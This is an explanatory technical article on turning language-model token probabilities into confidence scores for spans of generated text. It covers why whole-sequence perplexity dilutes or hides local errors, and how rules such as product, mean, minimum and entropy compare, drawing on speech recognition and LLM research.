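# Token probabilities as confidence for spans of generated text, and why whole-sequence perplexity does not locate uncertainty

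## How a language model scores text, and what a confidence score is for

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It writes one token at a time, and before each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the token it writes is therefore available without a reference answer or a second model. For this reason, researchers and engineers have tried to turn token probabilities into a confidence score, a number that tends to be high where the text is right and low where it is wrong. A reader could use such a score to decide which date to look up first, and a program could use it to pass doubtful answers to a person.

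Long outputs make this harder, because one output usually mixes correct parts with wrong ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) argues that finding and revising the faulty parts is more efficient than discarding a long and largely correct text. To help find those parts, a score has to apply to a span, a contiguous part of the output such as a name, a date, a claim or a line of code. Perplexity, a common summary measure, is a single number for the whole output.

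### From tokens to perplexity

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the output. At step $t$ the model conditions on a prefix, which consists of the prompt and the output written so far, and returns a distribution over the next token. The chain rule of probability multiplies these steps into a probability for the whole output:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

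The equation is exact. It does not treat tokens as independent, since every factor depends on everything before it. (For the same reason, a span's probability is conditional on the text that happens to precede it.)

The product on the right is the sequence likelihood. Each factor is a token probability, and its logarithm is the log-probability, which is zero for a certain token and increasingly negative for unlikely ones. Token entropy describes the whole distribution at one position, whichever token the model goes on to write: $H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token holds nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

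$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Take an invented painter, Marta Velin, whose year of birth is 1934. A model asked for one sentence about her writes "Marta Velin was born in 1931 in Graz." Real tokenisers might cut the surname or the year into pieces, but suppose that every word is one token, with these made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
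|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Velin | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| was | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| born | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| in | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 1931 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| in | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| Graz | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| . | 0.80 | −0.223 |

The nine probabilities multiply to a sequence likelihood of 0.0216. The log-probabilities sum to −3.84, or −0.426 per token, and the perplexity is $e^{0.426} \approx 1.53$. Loosely, this is the uncertainty of choosing among one and a half equally likely tokens at every step. Sequence likelihood shrinks with almost every added token, so shorter outputs tend to score higher. Dividing the log-likelihood by length removes this bias but replaces the nine token values with a single average.

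Suppose that at the position of the year the model gave 0.50 to 1934, 0.20 each to 1931 and 1929, and 0.10 to 1936. The entropy there is 1.22 (in natural-log units) whichever year the model writes. The negative log-probability is 1.61 for the wrong year it wrote, 1931, and would have been 0.69 for the correct year, 1934. Entropy also takes more data to compute. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, found that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so an outsider's entropy figure is probably slightly too low.

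The names vary from paper to paper. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists single-token probability, sequence likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and inverse perplexity as forms of "token confidence". Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.65 in the example.

Speech recognition had confidence estimators by 2000 and machine translation by 2009, many of them separate error detectors trained on labelled mistakes. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, put both tasks into one framework that needs no error labels and has measures for single tokens and whole sequences. They also compared how well log-probability and entropy detect wrong tokens in speech transcripts. On clean recordings, log-probability did slightly better, scoring 36.3 against 34.7 on a precision-recall measure where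 random guessing would score 3.8. Their explanation is that entropy relates to the chance of an error at a given position, while log-probability relates to the chance that the particular token there is wrong.

Machine translation still uses both. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) uses token probability and token entropy as its baselines for word-level confidence because they were the best unsupervised methods on its dataset. Most of the wider field has moved to question answering, as shown by a table of evaluation protocols in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025).

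### Perplexity of a reference text and perplexity of the model's own output

The word "perplexity" is used for two procedures that share a formula. In model evaluation, an evaluator runs human-written text through the model and records the probability it assigns to each token. Low perplexity then means that the model predicts the text well. Malinin and Gales did this with reference translations from English into German. The average negative log-probability per token was 1.46 for a single model and 1.33 for ten models combined, so the combination predicted the references better.

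When perplexity is used as a confidence score, it is computed on text the model has just generated. There is no reference text, and the score is used to judge which of the same model's outputs deserve more trust. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts et al., 2026) computes it over the generated tokens only, because including the prompt would mix in how likely the prompt's wording is. Low perplexity on human text does not show that a model's perplexity on its own output is a good confidence score, because a model that predicts human text very well may still give its own mistakes high probability.

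### The chance of writing a token and the chance that a statement is true

The 0.20 beside "1931" is the probability that the model writes "1931" next, given the prompt and the words "Marta Velin was born in". This probability is defined without reference to the year Velin was actually born.

Toney-Wails and Wails showed that the probability a model gives a token can differ greatly from the probability of the event the token describes. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about chance events and random choices, five times each in a plain version and five times in a version that added a word such as "fair" or "randomly". Both models answered "heads" to every coin flip, with a mean token probability of at least 0.998, and "4" to every die roll. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, compared with 0.167 for a real die. Adding "fair" raised DeepSeek-Chat's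 probability for "4" from 0.3 to 0.593, further from the correct value. The models were nearly certain to write "heads", which is an acceptable reply to "Flip a coin", but that certainty gives no information about how a coin will land.

The same gap appears in ordinary prose. A fact can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions and found that when a word is split into pieces, the later pieces receive higher certainty than the first, presumably because the first piece already determines the word. Punctuation, digits and mathematical symbols also scored higher than ordinary words, so the mix of characters in a response can shift its average.

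The confidence a model states in its output is a third quantity, often confused with these. If a model prints "I am 90% sure", the 90% is generated text, and its tokens have their own probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the printed number from both the next-token probability and the probability of a complete phrase.

Token probability probably tracks truth because of how models are trained. A model learns to predict text, so where many documents agree on a birth year, it learns to put most of the probability on that year. Where documents are few or disagree, it spreads the probability over several years, and whichever one it writes gets a small part. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, also found evidence of a link in mathematics. They plotted the running average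 of token probability through solutions that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote to school-level problems. The curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped at first, since many solutions open with the same phrases. The average then tended to rise where the final answer was correct and fall where it was wrong.

The link between probability and correctness depends on patterns in text, though, and it can fail badly. When Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to their English-to-German models, the models copied the French into the output with high confidence. In random pairs of one French and one English input, the French input got the higher perplexity only 18.5% of the time, so low perplexity was, if anything, a sign that the model had not translated the sentence.

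### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and ranking. It is well calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correctness, so that about 80% of spans with a score of 0.8 are correct. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and is good when correct spans score higher than incorrect ones.

Three metrics recur in the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups items into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct items, weighting each bin by its size. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much results improve when the least confident items go to a perfect corrector first, as a share of the best achievable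 improvement. A random order scores 0 and an ideal order scores 1. Amit and colleagues found PRR and AUROC almost perfectly correlated on their benchmark, so the two metrics probably lead to similar conclusions.

A score can do well on one property and badly on the other. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a model with an AUROC of 0.811 on medical questions and an ECE of 0.331. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were far too high. Conversely, if 70% of all spans are correct, giving every span a score of 0.7 produces an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which makes the score useless for finding errors.

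Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. On a hard arithmetic set where Llama-3.1-8B got 35% of the answers right, Ma and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the final-answer tokens and found an ECE of 0.622, which implies a typical confidence of about 0.97. They then fitted isotonic regression, which changes the scores without reversing their order, and the ECE fell to 0.064. This fix needs suitable labelled examples, since a correction fitted on the hard set made calibration worse on an easier one. But no order-preserving correction can move a wrong span's score below a right span's if it started above it, so a score meant to locate errors should be judged by how well it ranks spans.

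Both metrics have weaknesses. ECE depends on how the analyst sets the bins, as Moore and colleagues note, and AUROC depends on how correctness is judged. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a fraction $p$ of the labels flips at random, the measured value becomes $(1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + p$, so 10% noise turns a true 0.80 into 0.74. Systematic label errors can do more harm because they can favour one method over another. When the researchers chose the most flattering definition of correctness for each method, perplexity finished in the top three 44.4% of the time, up from 12.5%.

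### Pooled and within-output comparison

An AUROC for spans also depends on which spans the analyst compares. Amit and colleagues use the term macro-AUROC when correct and incorrect spans are pooled across all outputs, and micro-AUROC when spans are compared only with others from the same output. They warn that a model can have a high macro-AUROC because it scores correct spans from easy outputs above incorrect spans from hard ones, even if its scores don't separate correct from incorrect spans within any single output.

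Zhou and colleagues give a small example of how much pooled and within-output AUROC can differ. Their example uses several responses to one question, but the arithmetic is the same for several spans of one output. Output A has ten spans, nine of them correct, and every span scores 1. Output B has ten spans, one of them correct, and every span scores 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the within-output AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison within an output is a tie.

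The scores in this example come from broadcasting, which means giving every span in an output the same score, computed from the whole output. Because the spans within an output are all tied, whole-output perplexity used this way has a within-output AUROC of exactly 0.5 for any model, however high its pooled AUROC. Only the within-output comparison tests whether a score can locate an error. The pooled AUROC is still useful for judging whether the score can identify which outputs to check.

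Pooling hides the difference because most of the pairs it compares come from different outputs. If 100 outputs have the same length and the same number of errors, only one in a hundred pairs of a correct and an incorrect span comes from a single output. In Zhou and colleagues' study of responses to questions, 99.05% of the correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. One of their certainty measures was the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth, averaged over the response. It ranked the correct response higher in 80.1% of the pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of the pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the figure for different questions. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline result because it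 mixes the ability to separate right from wrong answers within each part of a benchmark with differences in difficulty between the parts.

The within-output comparison only works for outputs that contain both correct and wrong spans. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to leave out cases where the spans were all correct or all wrong, which left 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question.

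## What whole-sequence perplexity averages away

Broadcasting gives every span in an output the same perplexity. That number contains no information about where a weak token is, because perplexity depends only on the sum of the log-probabilities and how many there are, and neither changes when the scores are reordered. In the sentence about Marta Velin, swapping the scores of "Marta" (0.90) and "1931" (0.20) leaves the perplexity at 1.53, although the doubtful token is now the painter's first name. The nine scores have 90,720 distinct orders, and all of them give 1.53.

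This exercise reorders only the scores. Shuffling the words would change the prefixes, so the model would have to score the text again. Like the mean, the median and the lowest token probability are the same in any order, so using either instead does not show where the model was uncertain. Locating the uncertainty requires keeping each score with its position or computing a separate score for each span.

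### Dilution by length

In a long output, one low-probability token barely changes the perplexity, so a reader may not notice that there is a weak spot to look for. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, 199 of them with probability 0.95 and one, say a surname, with probability 0.01. The perplexity is about 1.077, compared with 1.053 if all 200 tokens had probability 0.95. It would also be 1.077 if every token had a probability of about 0.929, so perplexity can't distinguish one very unlikely token from slightly lower certainty throughout.

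Let $b$ be the negative log-probability of an ordinary token and $s$ that of the weak one. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{b} \cdot e^{(s-b)/T}$$

and the second factor, which is the whole effect of the weak token, approaches 1 as the length $T$ grows:

| Tokens in the output | Perplexity, all at 0.95 | Perplexity, one at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.053 | 1.322 |
| 200 | 1.053 | 1.077 |
| 2,000 | 1.053 | 1.055 |

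The three tokens around the surname (0.95, 0.01, 0.95) have a perplexity of about 4.8 at each of these lengths. This example makes the span score look slightly better than it is, because the span was chosen with the position of the low-probability token already known. With real output, someone has to decide which spans to score and what formula to use, and long correct texts also contain unlikely tokens.

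Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, looked for the effect in model-generated answers. Among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with a sharp local peak were wrong substantially more often. Answers with a low average and a high peak were riskier than any average-based score suggested. This is direct evidence that averaging discards useful information, though Xu and colleagues caution that a peak indicates a risk that the answer is wrong, not which token is wrong.

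Summing the log-probabilities without dividing by length does not locate the error either. The 200 tokens with the weak surname sum to −14.81 wherever the surname appears, and 289 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each sum to −14.82. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores depend on length when Llama 3.1 8B translates, summarises or solves school mathematics problems. Uncertainty measured by the sum rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell, even though both already divide by length. Translation quality hardly varied with length in most of the paper's tests, so in translation these trends are mostly bias.

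The sum's bias toward short answers can happen to be useful in mathematics. *TokUR* (2025) reports that dividing log-likelihood by length made it worse at detecting wrong solutions on three datasets, and that length alone, with shorter solutions counted as safer, was a competitive signal. The sum can therefore work well for judging a whole answer, but the answer's length is the same for every span in it, so length can't show which span is uncertain.

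### A wrong copy with log-perplexity near zero

The surname example uses invented probabilities, but Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that something similar must happen in a wide class of real architectures. In their test case, the model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to copy the bits. They measure the log-perplexity of the correct string, not of the string the model writes. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain of every token.

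The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with "compact position embeddings", a technical condition on how the model encodes each token's position that most common methods meet. The proof also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, and a fixed lower bound on every probability. The argument starts by supposing that the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string α, and that each correct bit has a probability above one half by a fixed margin.

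1. Take the first $N$ bits of α and flip one of them, at position $j$. Call the result β. As $N$ grows, the two prompts differ in an ever smaller fraction of their symbols.
2. A 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues states that such a model is continuous in this sense: if two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places, the model's output distributions are almost the same. For a long enough string, every bit of α therefore keeps a probability above one half even when the prompt contains β.
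3. Greedy decoding then writes α in reply to β, and the copy is wrong at position $j$.
4. Score the correct string β. Only its bit at position $j$ gets a low probability. The floor limits how much that bit can add to the sum, and the average divides it by $N$. The other terms almost equal those for α.

The log-perplexities of the correctly copied string and the miscopied one therefore approach each other. If the model gives each bit of α a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, the log-perplexity of β eventually falls below $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ plus any positive margin. If the model copies α with certainty, the log-perplexity of β goes to zero. For example, suppose the model gives 9,999 bits of a 10,000-bit copy a probability of 0.9999 each and the flipped bit a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity is about 1.001, even though the copy contains an error.

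Under random sampling, the conclusion also requires the string to be long enough for the continuity theorem to apply, while the expected number of random slips, at most $N\gamma$, stays well below one. If the string is too short, the theory makes no prediction about β.

Veličković and colleagues checked the result on a small Transformer trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model from Google. They used a string of zeros as α and the same string with a final 1 as β. As the strings grew longer, the two output distributions moved closer together and the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, but the probability of writing the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma curves are noisy because the model counts badly and sometimes predicts the end of the line or of its turn too early, so they show a trend rather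 than a clean match to the theorem.

The perplexity above is computed on a known target, but a confidence score applies to the model's own output, which here is α. Dividing by $N$ still shrinks the effect of any single low score, as in step 4, but α has no low score at the error. By step 2, the wrong bit that the model writes at position $j$ has a probability above one half, and close to 1 if the model was nearly certain of α. In generated text, token probabilities can therefore miss an error like this just as perplexity can.

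### Long documents and the few tokens that depend on them

Developers used low perplexity on long documents as evidence that a model could handle long inputs. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that perplexity did not match performance on most question-answering and summarisation tasks. LLaMA2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at once, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for long inputs. Most words in a report are predictable from the sentences just before them, so a model can have low perplexity without using the distant text.

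In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured perplexity on the answer tokens separately from the other tokens. They used the LongEval benchmark, in which a model has to retrieve a number from one of many lines. The expected reply is mostly set phrasing, plus the number, so an average over the whole reply mostly reflects the phrasing. As the prompt for the model Yi-6B-200K grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to 48%. Perplexity on the number rose from 1.49 to 2.08, with a peak of 2.39 in between, while perplexity on the other tokens stayed between 2.12 and 2.27. For a second model, CLEX-7B-64K, accuracy fell from 82% to 24% and perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, while perplexity on the other tokens barely changed.

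Ordinary documents do not come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues devised a test for them. A separate evaluator model scores each token $x_i$ twice, once with the full preceding text $l_i$ and once with only the last 4,096 tokens or so, $s_i$. A key token has to meet two conditions:

$$\ln p(x_i \mid l_i) - \ln p(x_i \mid s_i) > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln p(x_i \mid l_i) > -2$$

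The first condition requires that the distant text make the token at least about seven times as probable. The second requires that the token's probability be above about 0.135 given the full text, which excludes tokens that nobody could predict. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test, computed only over the key tokens.

Fang and colleagues computed both measures on 50 government reports and compared them with nine models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Since lower perplexity should go with better scores, a good measure has a correlation near −1. Ordinary perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33, while LongPPL had −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84. A softer version of LongPPL, which gives key tokens more weight but keeps the others in the average, had correlations of only −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17. Ordinary tokens are so numerous that they seem to outweigh the key ones even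 when each counts for less. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied nearly the same conditions to 10,000 government reports and counted only 1.42% of all tokens as key.

LongPPL has limits that also matter for confidence scores. The correlation almost vanished when Fang and colleagues dropped the second condition. It also failed when they used each model to select the key tokens for its own evaluation. Seven of the nine models then scored between 1.64 and 1.68, presumably because the selected tokens were ones each model already predicted well. Scoring a model's output with its own probabilities has a similar problem. An average over fewer tokens is also less stable, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL sometimes jumps to extreme values. Tokens selected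 for one purpose may not suit another. On short chains of reasoning, where distant text plays no part, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

### Token-level perplexity in minimal pairs

Fang and colleagues used an evaluator model to find the important tokens. With minimal pairs, the researcher knows these tokens in advance, because the two sentences differ in only one or a few words, as in "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* to test whether a difference in whole-text perplexity comes from the words that ought to cause it.

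Each of Prins and colleagues' prompts contains both sentences with labels, such as "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". In one version the labels are right, and in the other the sentences are swapped. A model passes if the correctly labelled version has the lower perplexity. To locate the difference, they compute the perplexity of each token, which is $1/p$ for a token with probability $p$, match the tokens of the two versions, and add up the absolute differences. The share that falls on the pivotal tokens, here "herself" and "himself", measures how much of the total change the expected words account for. They ran four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks, including one with nonsense words as a check on the method.

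Higher accuracy did not consistently correspond to a larger share of the shift in perplexity falling on the pivotal tokens. On pronoun agreement, the models could do well even when much of the shift fell on other tokens. Some of it fell on the full stop, where high perplexity can mean that the model expected the sentence to continue. A low token probability can therefore appear after the word that caused it.

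Prins and colleagues report that pivotal tokens explain at most about 50% of the shift on the pronoun, animacy and stereotype tasks, but almost all of it on a test of ambiguous sentences. These figures come from a normalised score that averages the shares of the individual pivotal tokens. If a pair has two pivotal tokens that together explain the whole shift, their average share is still only 50%, so the 50% limit may be partly due to the formula.

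Prins and colleagues used $1/p$ rather than the log-probability to keep the spikes at very unlikely tokens large. This choice also affects how much each token contributes. Suppose the probability of one pivotal token falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the probabilities of ten others fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The pivotal token accounts for 83% of the shift in $1/p$ but only 36% of the shift in log-probability. Whole-sequence perplexity averages log-probabilities, so the expected words probably contribute even less to it than the reported shares suggest.

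### Whether only the averaging is at fault

Fang and colleagues consider whether perplexity fails on long texts because log-likelihood is a flawed measure or because the tokens in the average are unrepresentative. They argue for the second explanation, and their correlations are good evidence for it. If that were the only reason, a better choice of tokens or a better summary would be enough to fix the problem.

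A few tokens with very high losses can also dominate the mean, which is the opposite of dilution. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Mean CE Fails*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the same questions. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, the model's average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on the correct answers rose by 60%, but the share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. Across all twelve passes, the failure rate correlated at 0.84 with the median token loss and at 0.27 with the mean. The choice between them mattered less in ordinary training runs of small story-writing models, where mean and median agreed on which version was better in 96% of comparisons.

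Results for speech are more mixed. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that continue a recording. The recordings contained an abrupt change, such as a change of speaker. In the stronger models, the loss jumped just after the change and soon settled. Restricting perplexity to the half-second after the change raised its correlation with human ratings of the models from 0.62 to 0.72, but average agreement with the human rankings on six separate tests fell from 0.444 to 0.400. Using the worst half-second anywhere in the recording instead raised that average to 0.502. Hsu and colleagues limit their claim to acoustic qualities and think whole-sequence perplexity very likely remains the best choice for meaning.

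Veličković and colleagues accept that their copying result is mainly about averaging, and that LongPPL might escape it. Their objection to the narrower diagnosis comes from a case with a single yes-or-no output, where there is nothing to average within an answer. Suppose that a model is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the probability $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity over a set of questions is

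$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

An iso-perplexity curve joins the combinations of confidence and accuracy that give the same perplexity. Suppose one model guesses at random, with 50% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6. A model with a confidence of 0.9 needs an accuracy of about 72% to match its perplexity, so selecting by perplexity would favour the random model over one that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.9. Perplexity can also favour a less accurate model that is more confident. A model that is right 77% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 gets a better perplexity than one that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6.

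To test this in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings of the trained lengths, log-perplexity and the accuracy measure had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

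The curves concern the choice between models. But in the same simple case, the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so no choice of tokens or summary can separate them. Real models vary in confidence from token to token, but a span score can locate errors only to the extent that the model is less confident where it is wrong.

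## Ways of combining token probabilities over a span

A span score combines several token probabilities into one number, and the choice of rule can change which of two spans looks more doubtful. Suppose a model writes a date as four tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.25, and elsewhere a name as eight tokens, each with probability 0.70. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens in the span, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given everything before it, and $H_i$ is the token entropy at that position.

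| Rule | Formula | Date | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_i p_i$ | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Geometric mean | $(\prod_i p_i)^{1/n}$ | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 10% quantile | the $\lceil n/10 \rceil$-th lowest $p_i$ | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean | $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$, where $\sum_i w_i = 1$ | 0.25 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
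| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i$ | needs whole distributions | needs whole distributions |
| Maximum token entropy | $\max_i H_i$ | needs whole distributions | needs whole distributions |

The two spans have almost the same score under the product, and a ten-token name with a probability of 0.70 for each token would score 0.028, below the date. The name scores clearly higher than the date under either mean or the minimum, whatever its length. The product is never higher than the minimum, which is never higher than the geometric mean, which is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so a cut-off chosen for one rule does not carry over to another.

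### The product as an exact probability

The product of the token probabilities is the conditional span probability, which is the probability of the span given the prefix the model wrote. If the model restarted from that prefix many times and sampled from its unmodified probabilities, it would write this same date in about 3.6% of the runs. By the chain rule, the product is exact without assuming that the tokens are independent. Hashimoto, Naim and Raman (2022), in *How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?*, used the product to score phrases that a model had labelled as places, years and so on, and reported that it was a reliable baseline.

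The product of the token probabilities suits spans in which every token has to be right, such as a date or an account number. But like sequence likelihood, it falls with length, so a reader who checks the lowest products first will spend much of their time on long names. The product is the probability of one exact string, so it is low when the model divides its probability among several correct wordings.

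### Means, minima and entropies

Taking the $n$-th root removes this effect of length and gives the geometric mean, which is the inverse of span perplexity. The span perplexity is 2.30 for the date and 1.43 for the name. The geometric mean describes how typical the phrase is per token, but it dilutes a single weak token, as whole-output perplexity does on a larger scale. If seven tokens of an eight-token name have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.74, so this name looks safer than one whose tokens all have a probability of 0.70. The arithmetic mean is even less sensitive to a single weak token. Lowering the 0.10 to 0.0001 reduces the geometric mean from 0.74 to 0.31, but the arithmetic mean only from 0.88 to 0.87.

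Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, interpret the arithmetic mean as the expected proportion of correct tokens, which holds if the token probabilities are calibrated. For the date, this means that about two of the four tokens are expected to be correct, and a date with only two correct tokens is wrong.

The geometric mean, arithmetic mean and minimum of a span's token probabilities are not themselves probabilities of any event. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about length-normalised likelihood. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each time choosing between two options with probability 0.5. Each of the four possible strings has a product of 0.25, and these products sum to 1. The geometric mean, arithmetic mean and minimum are all 0.5 for every string, so each of these scores sums to 2 across the four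 strings. A geometric mean can still be useful for ranking spans, but a value of 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance of anything unless someone has calibrated the score on labelled examples.

The minimum is the natural choice for detecting a weak token. It does not depend on the number of weak tokens: four tokens at 0.25 have the same minimum as the date, although their product is only 0.004. It also tends to fall as spans get longer, because even correct text contains unlikely tokens. If a random 2% of the tokens in correct text had a probability below 0.10, about 10% of correct five-token spans and 98% of correct 200-token outputs would contain at least one. A low quantile is less sensitive to such tokens, but only in long spans. In spans of up to ten tokens, the 10% quantile is the minimum. In a 200-token output, it is the twentieth-lowest probability, so a single wrong surname would hardly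 affect it.

Mean and maximum token entropy measure how open the model's choices were, on average or at the most open position. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators.token_entropy module*, part of a software library for estimating uncertainty, provides the entropy of each token and the mean over the output. Outsiders often see only the $K$ most probable tokens, so Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, rescale those $K$ probabilities to sum to 1, compute their entropy $H_i^{(K)}$ and convert it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

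$$1 - \frac{H_i^{(K)}}{\ln K}$$

For the four possible birth years in the Marta Velin example (0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10), this gives 0.12. The lowest such value in a span corresponds to the maximum entropy. Entropy ignores which token the model wrote, so it can be low even when that token was unlikely. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17, whichever of the four the model writes.

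Bouchard and colleagues also compared the rules on Python programs generated by five models. The minimum had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean for the three Gemini models, with the largest gap being 0.762 to 0.580, while the geometric mean was slightly ahead for the two GPT-4o models. These scores are for whole programs. Testing which rule best finds a wrong span inside an output would require exact labels for every span.

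### Word confidence in speech recognition

Speech recognition needed a rule for combining token probabilities early on, because recognisers output tokens while their users want to know which words to check. Older recognisers did not need such a rule because, as Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, they kept a graph of competing word sequences and could compute each word's probability from it. Newer systems use a single neural network to turn audio into text, which produces token probabilities but no built-in word score.

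Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, compared the sum, minimum and average of a word's token log-probabilities on four test sets. The sum ranks words as the product of the probabilities does, and the average ranks them as the geometric mean does. On clean audiobook recordings, the AUROC was 0.824 for the sum, 0.825 for the minimum and 0.809 for the average. On the hardest set, short texts read by volunteers, it was 0.648, 0.627 and 0.609, in the same order. Across all the tests, the sum and the minimum were significantly better than the average but not significantly different from each other. Oneață and colleagues attribute this to word length, because words with more tokens were wrong more often. A score that falls with length therefore does better partly because of length, an advantage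 that may not carry over to names and dates in written text.

The best rule also depends on the token score it combines. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, tested the arithmetic mean, the minimum and the product on two types of recogniser. For plain token probabilities, the product worked best. They then tried a form of entropy they could tune to be more sensitive to unlikely tokens. With this score, switching from the mean to the minimum raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.859 for one recogniser but lowered it from 0.903 to 0.880 for the other. They conclude that the rule matters less than the sensitivity of the token score, but the gain of 0.064 for the first recogniser is not negligible.

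Convention has also influenced the choice of rule. Jia and Van hamme list the mean, minimum, maximum and product, and adopt the mean because Qiu and colleagues, who tried no other rule, had used it.

A trained model can do better than any fixed rule if labelled transcripts are available. On voice searches, Qiu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.873 by averaging raw token probabilities, 0.885 by averaging the scores of a trained token-level model, and 0.928 by training directly on whether each word was correct. Jia and Van hamme built a far smaller model, with about 400 parameters. Its inputs include the sum of the word's token scores, the number of tokens, and the worst rank of any of those tokens among the recogniser's options. The rank helps because many recognisers choose the transcript with the best total score, which can include tokens that were not the most probable at their position.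 A token ranked second can have a probability of at most 0.5, however good the transcript is. This model reduced the word-level ECE from 1.67% to 0.35%.
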